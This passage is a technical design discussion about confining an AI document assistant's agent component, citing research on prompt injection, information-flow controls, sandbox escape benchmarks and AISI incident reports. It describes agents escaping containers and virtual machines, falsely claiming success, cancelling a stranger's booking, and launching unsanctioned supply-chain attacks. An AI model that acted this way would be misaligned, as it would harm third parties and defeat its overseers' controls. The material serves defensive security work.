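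Hiding a credential prevents theft but not misuse, since a component can still ask the broker to act with it. The token itself should therefore permit as little as possible. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes a permission in terms of four elements, which the assistant could fill in as follows for component C:

- **Principal:** component C, acting for this user.
- **Action:** generate text.
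- **Resource:** one model on the assistant's account with the vendor.
- **Conditions:** only during this call, for at most ten minutes.

CoSAI recommends that tokens identify both the agent and the person it acts for, so that logs can distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. If one agent delegates work to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first, and revoking a permission should also revoke any permissions derived from it. Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. CoSAI notes that a fixed database password and a reusable network key increased the damage in the Hugging Face breach.

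Not every service issues tokens this narrow. A mail provider might offer permission to send mail but no way to restrict the recipients. The broker then has to keep the broad token and enforce that limit itself.

### When to ask the user

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or connected to the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each prompt as they received more of them, which made an approval weaker evidence that anyone had considered the request.

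Asking the user to approve every command would be impractical for component C. At 40 commands a minute, a ten-minute call would produce 400 prompts, which would take more than half an hour to answer at five seconds each. Most users of a document assistant also cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, which is why Anthropic gave Claude Cowork a fixed boundary instead of asking about each command.

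An operating-system sandbox makes many of these questions unnecessary. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The same reduction would still leave component C with 64 prompts per call. The figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users. Still, it shows that a tighter boundary can make an agent more convenient to use.

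A second model can also review actions in place of the user, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than it should, and blocks roughly 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic presents it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

Approval is much more useful for rare actions that nobody can undo. CoSAI recommends human involvement in high-impact or irreversible actions, and OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* gives plugin developers similar advice. For example, an assistant mails a summary at most once, and the user can easily tell whether the recipient is the intended one, which a sandbox cannot check. The assistant should display the exact recipient and text, then send only that message. The NVIDIA team likewise wants a fresh approval each time an agent needs an exception to its limits, because a single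 approval that covers later requests does not protect the user enough.

The host has to decide which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex always asks for approval before a tool call that the tool's own description marks as destructive. This helps when tools are labelled correctly, but a destructive tool with a missing or false label could bypass the rule. The assistant should therefore build the approval request into its own mail function, which component C cannot alter.

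Some actions should be impossible for users to approve. The employee in Anthropic's exercise ran the malicious prompt willingly and might well have approved each step, so the assistant should have no dialog that lets a user release the mail credential to a component.

### Containment and authorisation

The NVIDIA team considers three controls mandatory for agents that run commands:

- Block network connections except to known-good destinations.
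- Block writes outside the agent's workspace.
- Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

The rule on configuration files is necessary because these files can define commands that the host later runs outside the sandbox. The team allows no exceptions, even with the user's approval. The team wants the operating system to enforce the limits, because a check on the agent's original command cannot control the programs that the command then starts. The team recommends, but does not require, blocking reads outside the workspace and keeping secrets away from the agent.

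These three controls would have stopped the transfer in Anthropic's February exercise, provided the outside address was not on the list. They would not have stopped the upload from Claude Cowork, which went to a known-good destination. They would also miss a case described by CoSAI, in which a consumer agent built on Claude cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked while booking a gym class. The gym's booking system failed to check whose reservation it was, and the agent used only access it had legitimately received.

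CoSAI uses this case to separate containment, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from authorisation, which determines what it may do there. A rule that the agent may cancel only its own user's reservations would have prevented the harm. The gym should have enforced that rule, and a broker could have done so too, but only with enough information about the booking system to identify the user's reservations. This makes authorisation harder to provide in general than a list of domains.

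Authorisation also depends on containment, because a program that can open its own connections can bypass the broker. The NVIDIA controls are therefore a sensible minimum, and any agent that acts on outside accounts also needs CoSAI's rules. In the assistant, containment is almost enough for the programs that component C writes, because they use no outside service. Authorisation matters for requests to the model vendor and for sending mail.

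### The complete grant for component C

The grant below applies when a vendor runs the model. Component C's programs run in a microVM, and its agent loop runs in a separate confined process.

| Resource | What component C receives | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected folder | Programs can read a copy, without links that lead outside the folder | Assistant makes the copy; microVM attaches it read-only |
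| Scratch space | Programs can read and write up to 1 GB, which the assistant erases after the call | Size of the scratch disk |
| Other files | Only component C's own software, read-only | MicroVM and the loop's process sandbox |
| Network | No direct access for the programs or the loop | MicroVM has no network device; the loop's sandbox blocks connections |
| Model service | The loop can request text from one model, with web retrieval and file storage turned off | Broker |
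| Vendor token | None; the broker adds a token that expires within ten minutes | Broker |
| Mail | None; the assistant sends a summary only after the user confirms the recipient and text | Assistant |
| Duration | All access ends with the call, or after ten minutes | Assistant |

If the model runs on the user's computer, the broker passes the loop's text to a confined local runtime instead, and the vendor token is unnecessary.

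Suppose a prompt injection in an invoice controls every program that component C writes. Those programs can read the rest of the selected folder, use up the call's time and disk space, and print text that the loop sends to the vendor. They cannot upload the folder to an attacker's account, because the broker accepts neither a destination nor a key from component C. They can still influence the summary, so the assistant must treat it as untrusted text.

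## Taking the component's output back into the host

A component that never leaves its sandbox can still change the host, because the host acts on what the component returns. Suppose hidden instructions in an invoice have taken over component C, but its microVM keeps C's programs from affecting anything outside. The document assistant receives only a single string from C, which it parses, stores and displays. It might also run part of the string, or pass it to another model that follows instructions in it. All of this happens with the assistant's permissions, and the microVM cannot limit it.

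The effect can also be delayed. If the assistant saves its summaries and later gives them to a model to answer the user's questions, words that a supplier put in an invoice in March can influence an answer in June. Erasing the scratch directory after the call does not remove the saved summaries.

### Rules for each form of output

The risk generally rises with the number of things a component can express and the complexity of the software that interprets them.

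| Form | Example | Rule for the host | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | "Invoice", from a list of 16 types | Accept exact matches only | The label is wrong |
| Structured data | A date and an amount | Enforce a strict schema, then check each value where the host uses it | A valid value is false or harmful |
| Free text | A summary | Display it as plain text and never evaluate it | The text misleads a person or another model |
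| File | A cleaned-up spreadsheet | Restrict its name and format, and treat it as untrusted in every program that opens it | The file exploits a flaw in one of those programs |
| Code | A script or macro | Run it only in a sandbox as strict as the component's own | The code does anything that sandbox allows |

**Labels.** If the component's output doesn't exactly match a label on the allowed list, the host should reject it instead of guessing the closest one. The host must also be able to tolerate the effects of any label on the list, because an attacker may choose any of them. A label that makes the host delete a folder is more dangerous than a long summary that the user only reads.

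**Structured data.** A schema for invoices could require one of 16 document types, a date from 2017 to 2026 and an amount below 1,000,000.00, and forbid all other fields. The parser also needs to limit the size and nesting of its input, because it runs with the assistant's permissions.

A schema checks a value's form, but whether the value is safe depends on how the assistant uses it. For example, the component could return a valid file name that belongs to the file holding the mail credential. If the assistant opened that file with its own access, it would be a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records. It is safer for the assistant to draw up a numbered list of documents and for the component to return a number from that list.

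A supplier's name that is harmless in a text box could act as markup in a web page, a formula in a spreadsheet or a command in a database query. The assistant should make the name safe for each destination separately, for example by passing it to the database as a parameter. It should also check and use its own copy of the value, as RLBox requires hosts to do for components in the same process.

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend validating everything a tool returns and filtering it again before it reaches the user or an outgoing channel such as email. Their suggestions include looking for known injection phrases, but attackers can reword their instructions, so this check can only supplement the others.

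**Free text.** The assistant should display a summary without loading images or turning web addresses into links. It should never search the text for commands. Even then, a summary could include an instruction to call a fraudulent phone number, and no sandbox can prevent the user from believing it.

**Files.** A file outlasts the sandbox it was written in, and many programs may read it even if the user never opens it. A search indexer reads its text, a file manager draws a preview, and a code editor may load settings from its folder. Fadilpašić (July 2026) reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that trusted programs outside the sandbox could act on files that coding agents had produced inside it.

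The assistant should choose each file's name and extension itself, accept only a few simple formats, and refuse links, executable files and anything that another program would read as configuration. It should keep the accepted files in a separate directory and open them in a confined viewer. This protection weakens once the user copies a file elsewhere, so it is worth converting the file to a simpler format first. For example, a spreadsheet reduced to plain values can no longer contain macros.

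**Code.** The assistant should never pass returned text to a function that evaluates it. This rule also covers macros, templates and saved objects in formats such as pickle, which can all contain instructions. If the user wants to keep a script that component C wrote, the assistant can save it as text, but running it requires a new sandbox with its own limits.

### A shared context is unprotected memory

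A language model's context is the single sequence of text it works from, including the user's request, tool descriptions, documents and the model's own earlier replies. It is much like an address space that every component can write to. Processors can mark a region of memory as data that must not run as code, but a context has no reliable equivalent, so a sentence from an invoice can influence the model's next action just as one from the user can.

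In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents in May 2026: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, where a tool's intermediate results could affect how the agent used the next tool. Summarising a long context sometimes removed old text, but none of the four had a deliberate isolation policy. Summarising can also make matters worse, because the agent may save injected text to its long-term memory.

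Pirch and colleagues then tried 16 attack scenarios, counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. OpenClaw was vulnerable to all 16, NemoClaw to 11, and IronClaw and Nanobot to seven each. IronClaw's total is low partly because four scenarios did not apply to it. In all four agents, one user could obtain another's data, and an attacker could make the agent message people it should not have. Many scenarios targeted files, logs and settings, so the totals reflect more than the harm from shared contexts.

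Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a context that contains only the data it needs, with explicit inputs and outputs. They also suggest labelling each piece of text with its origin. Other researchers have built systems around both ideas.

### IsolateGPT's separate models

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, present a system that gives each third-party app its own process, model instance and memory. A trusted hub receives the user's request and chooses an app. If that app needs another one, the exchange works as follows:

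1. The app's model decides what it needs, for example a file from the user's cloud storage.
2. An operator, which is ordinary code without a model, asks the hub for the function and receives the permitted message formats.
3. The operator sends a request in that format. The system drops malformed requests.
4. The hub asks the user for permission, with a warning if its own plan did not include the exchange, and then relays the request.
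5. The answer returns by the same route, with the same checks.

In one test, a malicious ride-booking app tried to add $10 to a competitor's fares. It succeeded when the apps shared a context and failed in IsolateGPT because its instructions never reached the model that handled the competitor's app.

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended benchmark. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, and each dialog carried a warning. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 7.6%, depending on how often users ignored the warnings. The benchmark contained only attacks, so it does not measure how often harmless requests would trigger a warning.

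Wu and colleagues suggest that operators might validate dates, whole numbers and web addresses without involving the user. This is reasonable for dates and numbers, but a correctly formed web address can carry a secret to an attacker's server. The system doesn't address attacks within a single app, so a malicious invoice could still corrupt the summary from the app that reads it.

### Planning before reading

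The dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, separates the model that chooses actions from the model that reads untrusted text. For example, a user might ask the assistant to summarise the Invoices folder and send the result to her accountant.

1. A privileged model receives the request and a list of tools, but no documents. It plans three steps: read the folder, obtain a summary and mail it to the accountant.
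2. Ordinary code carries out the plan. It gives the documents to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The quarantined model returns a summary, which the code stores without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The code mails the stored summary to the accountant.

When the plan is fixed, instructions hidden in an invoice can change the summary but cannot add a step. Del Rosario and colleagues point out that a fixed plan does not protect the data passed between steps. In their example, an agent finds a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive. Malicious text in the report could reach the chief executive through the planned steps.

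CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds checks on the data. Its privileged model writes the plan in a restricted form of Python, which an interpreter runs. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). CaMeL's term for these labels is "capabilities", although they describe data and do not grant access to resources. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. For the assistant, a policy could block an email if the recipient's address came from a document or if the recipient may not read one of the summary's sources.

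Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the plan is to write to the supplier when an invoice is overdue, the invoice's author can control whether the assistant writes. A plan should therefore contain only branches that would be acceptable if an attacker chose between them.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents working together, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read job applications from a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated the two. An instruction hidden in the database caused the messaging agent to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

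CaMeL worked correctly inside each agent, but the protection failed when the coordinator put the database text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any system of two or more agents that has an untrusted data source and lets agents pass tool results to one another in their instructions.

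Multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending the instruction and the data separately. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a test with five models and 949 attacks on each, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the individual CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the test is probably weak evidence about stronger attackers.

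The document assistant would have the same problem if it put component B's summary into an instruction for component C. It should instead pass the summary to C as a document, and C's guarantee would then have to cover it like any other file.

### The LLMbda calculus

Labels protect data only if the interpreter always tracks them. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps in CaMeL. Its interpreter can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a branch. CaMeL also doesn't track information that leaks through its retry loop, where each attempt can reveal one bit by whether the policy blocks it. At that rate, the 320-bit mail token could leak in 320 attempts.

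Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such gaps. It has precise rules for how every operation treats labels. A value might be labeled U for untrusted, S for secret, or both, and a result computed from several values combines their labels.

Conversations with a model have labels too. Sending an invoice to the model makes the conversation untrusted (U), and every later reply inherits that label. A program can avoid this by having the model read the invoice in a temporary copy of the conversation, then discarding the copy. The summary is still labeled U, but the main conversation is not. Tools can check labels before they act, so a developer can write the dual-model pattern in the language instead of having it fixed in the system.

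The main theorem concerns what an observer can learn from a program's results. Take two runs that are identical except for their secret data, and an observer who sees only results without the label S. If both runs always finish, the observer sees every possible result with the same probability in each run, and so learns nothing about the secret. If a run may fail to finish, the theorem allows a limited difference:

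Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the first and second runs fail to finish, and Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all visible results. If the runs fail to finish 4% and 10% of the time, Δ is at most 0.07. By the same theorem, untrusted data can influence results that lack the label U only by affecting whether the program finishes.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that generate and run code. It makes no assumption about how well the model behaves, so it still holds if a prompt injection controls every reply. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and the same Lean code runs the agents. The guarantee still depends on several conditions:

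- Developers must label every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.
- All data sources must be inside the program. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would include external tools and data.
- The theorem does not cover the time a run takes, which is one of Lampson's covert channels.
- The program must not use "endorse", an operation that marks untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data cannot expose secrets, but it can let an attacker's data reach a tool that should have refused it.

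Some tasks are impossible without endorsement. If the user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, the payment details have to come from the file. Garby and colleagues tested an agent called Randori that could endorse data, and the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the task was to make a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, the agent resisted the attack but could not do the task.

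### What separation costs in task success

| Design | Test | Measured effect on task success |
|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | Tasks that need several apps to collaborate | None; 95% with and without isolation |
| CaMeL without policies | 112 industrial maintenance tasks, five models | 21.6 points lower on average; 13.4 lower for the two strongest models |
| Multi-CaMeL without policies | The same 112 tasks | A further 3.2 points lower; 0.85 for the two strongest models |
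| CaMeL with policies turned on | 16 banking tasks, two models | Fell from 66.7% and 70.8% to 37.5% for both |
| Randori, with labels always enforced | The same 16 banking tasks, three models | 64.6% to 75% |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, at comparable task performance. Task performance dropped more in the later tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned policies off, so the loss they measured came largely from planning before reading. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches it has already planned. If component C worked this way, it might fail on a folder containing an unexpected type of archive.

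Garby and colleagues measured the additional loss of useful work caused by the policies on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo. With so few tasks, the margins of error are wide, at 21 to 27 points either way for CaMeL. The policies clearly blocked useful work, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Randori avoided much of this loss, partly by endorsing data. Without endorsement, its success rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

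IsolateGPT had no measured loss of functionality, but it is less restrictive, because its apps can read data and then decide what to do. Its main drawbacks are longer running times and permission prompts. The increase in running time was less than 30% for about three-quarters of the queries.

The microVM already limits what the programs that component C writes can do, so the assistant does not need CaMeL for them. It would need a design like CaMeL if documents could influence the host's own actions, such as choosing who receives a summary.

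### How much the return path can carry

A component's output can also leak information to anyone who sees it. A call with N possible outputs can leak at most log₂ N bits. A call that returns one of 16 labels can therefore leak at most 4 bits, and 10,000 such calls can leak at most 40,000 bits, or 5 kB.

Free text can carry far more information than a label. If a model's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens (text fragments), each token carries up to 16 bits, so a 500-token reply can carry up to 8,000 bits, 2,000 times as much as a 4-bit label.

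| Output of one call | Most bits per call | Most data in 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16 labels | 4 | 5 kB |
| Document type, date and amount | 42 | 53 kB |
| 500 fragments of text | 8,000 | 10 MB |
| 20,000 printable ASCII characters | 131,000 | 164 MB |

The second row uses the invoice schema described earlier, with 16 types, 3,652 dates and 100 million amounts. The host can lower the limit by accepting only dates and amounts that appear in the document. If the document contains eight dates and 30 amounts, it falls to about 12 bits.

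These are upper limits, and a reply that used all 8,000 bits would look like nonsense. But a readable summary could still encode the entire mail token if the model had two equally natural choices at each of 320 points in the text.

The host also has to count outcomes other than a normal reply. A component that can return one of 16 labels or fail has 17 possible outcomes, which can carry up to 4.09 bits. Its response time can carry more information.

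The same calculation bounds how much an attacker can influence the host. Garby and colleagues use it to justify endorsing a label from a small fixed list, since an attacker who controls the label can pass on at most log₂ n bits, where n is the number of labels. The number of bits does not measure the possible harm, however, because a single bit is enough to approve a payment.

### Narrowing component B's output

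Suppose the user has a folder of bids from competing suppliers and wants to mail a summary of the contract terms to one of them. A malicious weights file, or instructions that this supplier hid in its bid, could make component B reveal a rival's price. A price below 1,000,000.00 fits in 27 bits.

| What component B returns | Most bits per call | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of up to 20,000 ASCII characters | 131,000 | A detailed summary |
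| Summary of 500 fragments | 8,000 | A short summary |
| The numbers of five sentences out of 400 | 36 | Five quotations, with no rewording or synthesis |
| One of 16 labels | 4 | A category, but no summary |

For the third option, the assistant copies the five sentences component B chose from the folder and puts them in document order, so B cannot encode anything in their order. B's choice of sentences can still carry 36 bits, more than enough for the rival's price, and B could also simply choose the sentence that states it. Only the label, at 4 bits a call, carries too little information to reveal the exact price in one call. It would take seven calls, but the label is no use as a summary.

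Narrowing the output therefore protects large secrets much better than small ones. If a summary will leave the computer, the assistant should give component B only documents the recipient may read. This applies the idea behind CaMeL's reader labels before the call and protects the other bids whatever the summary contains.

Labels are more useful when the assistant needs to act on component B's output. If the user wants the assistant to file documents automatically, component B can return one of 16 categories in a separate call, and the assistant can put a link to the document in the matching folder. The worst result is a misfiled link, and the user loses nothing by limiting the output to a category, because filing needs only that. Under component B's current guarantee, the host takes no action based on the output, so the developers would have to add an exception for filing.

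For ordinary summaries, free text is worth the risk if the assistant displays it only as plain text and takes three further precautions:

1. Read at most 80,000 bytes, enough for 20,000 characters in the standard UTF-8 encoding, and reject anything longer or incorrectly encoded.
2. Remove invisible characters and control codes, which could hide text from the user.
3. Save the summary with a label that records the folder and model it came from, and treat it as an untrusted document if a model reads it later.

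## Testing whether the boundary holds

The document assistant's developers have now chosen a microVM for component C's programs, limited what C can reach and set rules for its output. They still need evidence that these limits work on a real computer, and three kinds of test can supply it:

- A **configuration test** checks whether the limits in force match the written policy.
- An **escape test** tells a capable model to get out of the sandbox and gives it time to try.
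- A **conduct test** gives a model an ordinary task and records whether it exceeds its permissions when nobody has asked it to.

Good results on one test don't make up for missing results on another. If a model keeps to its task during a test, the result doesn't show whether the sandbox would have stopped it from doing something else. Even a sandbox that has withstood many attacks is of little use if someone installs it with network access enabled.

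### Checking the configuration against the policy

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler et al., 2025) presents 51 hand-written tests for Linux systems that run code generated by language models. Each test attempts one thing that malicious code might do.

| What the tests attempt | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the system, its folders and its files | 19 | List the environment variables |
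| Change files, their contents or their permissions | 17 | Delete a file |
| Communicate with the outside | 8 | Look up a hostname |
| Disrupt or take over the system | 7 | Fill the disk |

A successful attempt isn't always a fault. For example, code in a well-configured container can usually read the time zone, which many programs need. The developers therefore have to decide what the result of each test should be before they run it. For component C, creating a file should work in the scratch directory and fail everywhere else, and a web request should always fail.

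Rabin and colleagues ran the tests on an installation of Dyff, a framework for assessing AI models. The results largely confirmed that the installation was ready for untrusted code. They also showed that the container exposed environment variables, the named settings a process receives when it starts, which sometimes include access keys. That finding led to a review of how Dyff configured its containers.

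A single web request from inside the sandbox would also have exposed the misconfiguration in Anthropic's test environments.

Experienced teams also make configuration errors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a router in the network was still misconfigured, which let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

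Configuration tests use so few resources that they can run on every computer, but they find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. They also have to run in the same place as the component. Component C needs one set of tests inside the microVM and another inside the agent loop's process, because the two have different limits.

Before running tests, developers can compare what different sandboxes are designed to do. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* by georgebuilds defines seven layers of defence, including isolating the agent from the host and limiting resources, and seven categories of threat. It rates products on strength, granularity and portability, with strength scored from 0 to 4. Developers can use the resulting profile to find the layers a product leaves unprotected and choose another product to cover them.

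The scores apply to a product, so they cannot replace a test of one installation. A container run in Docker's privileged mode is much weaker than Docker's score would suggest. The scores for different layers also should not be averaged. In the Claude Cowork case, strong isolation from the host did not stop the upload, because the weakness was in the network rules. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* gives its scoring method as instructions for a language model, so some scores may come from a model's reading of a product's documentation rather than a test.

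### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, from the University of Oxford and AISI, measured how well models can escape from containers with known weaknesses. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks in three layers:

- Four concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers.
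- Eight concern the container runtime, including unsafe settings such as privileged mode.
- Six concern the kernel.

In each task, the model can run commands inside a container and has to read a file outside it. The model is told to escape, but not which weakness the container has. The container runs inside a virtual machine that holds the file, so a model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine. AISI calls this a "sandbox-within-a-sandbox".

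A run counts as a success only if the model submits the exact text of the file. This rule matters because some models report success when they have failed. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 86.7% of its failed runs.

Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete them. In the original results, published in March 2026, each model attempted each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Many runs cost only about $1. The larger models had high success rates on levels 1 and 2, which include common misconfigurations. On level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs (95% confidence interval 26% to 56%). No model succeeded on levels 4 and 5, which include the hardest kernel tasks.

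The finding that no model succeeded on levels 4 and 5 was out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. The rates below for the newer models are calculated from the failure counts Marchand and colleagues reported, assuming each model again made 90 attempts.

| Model | Token limit | Runs that escaped |
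|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | About 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | About 84% |

The revised paper also gives a figure of 56% for Opus 4.5. That is ten of 18 tasks, so it is probably the share of tasks the model solved at least once, and the comparable figure for Mythos Preview is 100%. Part of the improvement may come from the larger token limit. In the original tests, success rose steadily as models used more tokens, and Marchand and colleagues warn that if models never succeed at one token limit, a vulnerability may still exist.

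The figures for some models also reflect how readily they stop or refuse to continue. GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens in 92.3% of its failed runs, and it sometimes refused to continue without proof of authorisation. Its rate of 27% is therefore a poor guide to what it could do if it continued. A tester who used only GPT-5.2 might conclude that a weak container was safe.

All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed escape attempts ended with an unresponsive sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count these crashes as failures to escape because a crash in real use would end the agent's attempt and attract attention. The assistant's developers should also treat them as sandbox failures, because a component that can crash its host compromises the host's availability.

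Every task contained a deliberate weakness, so the benchmark measures how likely a model is to exploit a weakness that the developers have overlooked. It does not measure how often a model would escape from a well-configured, up-to-date container. Models also found four unplanned ways out through faults in the test's own set-up, which the testers then closed.

### An escape from a virtual machine

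A test of ordinary virtual machines is more relevant to Component C's programs, which run in a microVM. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) describes such a test by Artem Dinaburg, one of the firm's researchers. Schneier (2026) publicized the test the following month in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

Dinaburg used a preview version of GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. According to CyberInsider, he told the agent to break out of a Linux virtual machine and read a file on the host. The agent could download software, read source code and build its own tools, and it worked for hours without help.

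SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* reports that the agent first escaped by exploiting a known flaw in the host's kernel, which lacked the update that fixed it. No public exploit existed, so the agent wrote its own, and an early attempt froze the host. After Dinaburg updated the host, the agent escaped again by combining previously unreported flaws, including one in the networking code that served the virtual machine.

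The test shows that a capable model can defeat a virtual machine, but not how often, because it involved one researcher and one computer. Dinaburg ran the agent on the host and let it log in to the virtual machine, because he expected failed attempts to crash the virtual machine. This gave the agent an advantage over component C, because it could examine the host directly, while a program inside component C's microVM would have to infer what the host was running.

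Component C's microVM has no network device, so its programs could not attack the networking code that failed in the second escape. Removing the device does not protect against the first kind of flaw, because the microVM still depends on the host's kernel. The developers should therefore install kernel updates quickly and remove every virtual device that component C does not need.

Other sandboxes have failed against recent models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host.

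### What models did when nobody asked

A model that can escape its sandbox will not necessarily try. In July 2026, AISI collected some evidence on this by accident, while testing how well seven models could attack a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in ten of which (8.2%) an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to add malicious code to software that its target may use. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

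The rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, acting outside its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models stayed within their tasks in all 44 of their runs.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking. It stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. The agents broke the rules of the exercise, which no mechanism enforced. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits.

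AISI then built a test for this behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times. In each scenario, a model took over a difficult security exercise after many failed attempts and appeared to have internet access. Another language model simulated the results of the first model's actions, so nothing it did affected a real system. The cyber classifiers were off again.

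Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never carried out a complete attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Souly and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because some runs ended while the model was still working towards an attack.

They also tested clearer instructions on the ten scenarios that had most often led to such behaviour. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" reduced complete attacks by GPT-6 Astra from 26 of 50 runs to four of 49. Instructions are therefore worth improving, but they are not reliable enough to depend on, since 8% of runs still ended in a complete attack despite an explicit prohibition.

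On the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The test always sent the same automatic reply, telling the model to continue using its best judgement, and the model treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Component C's agent loop should therefore answer "no" to any request for more access when no person is there to consider it.

### Why the rates disagree

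*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for eight models in the same kind of simulation. OpenAI has also tested whether its models exceed their permitted scope on difficult or impossible tasks. Its *GPT-6 Astra* gives results obtained without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

| Model | AISI, July, live internet | AISI, September, simulation | AISI, November, simulation | OpenAI's test |
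|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 21% | Not tested | 60% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 29.2% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 6.3% | 7% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The July column counts any unsanctioned action, the two simulations count attempts to deliver malicious code, and OpenAI's test counts any action beyond the permitted scope. These differences could explain some of the gaps in the table, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's test. A rate from one set of scenarios is evidently a weak predictor of behaviour in another, and none of these tests involved summarising documents.

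The remaining models in the November test had rates of 8% (Opus 4.8), 1% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) and 0% (Opus 5.5). Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently conclude that Anthropic's newer models are better behaved, because the newer models were much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

Awareness of the simulation may have had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Astra, making it attack more readily than it would on the real internet. In 89% of runs, it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. But in the September test it sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

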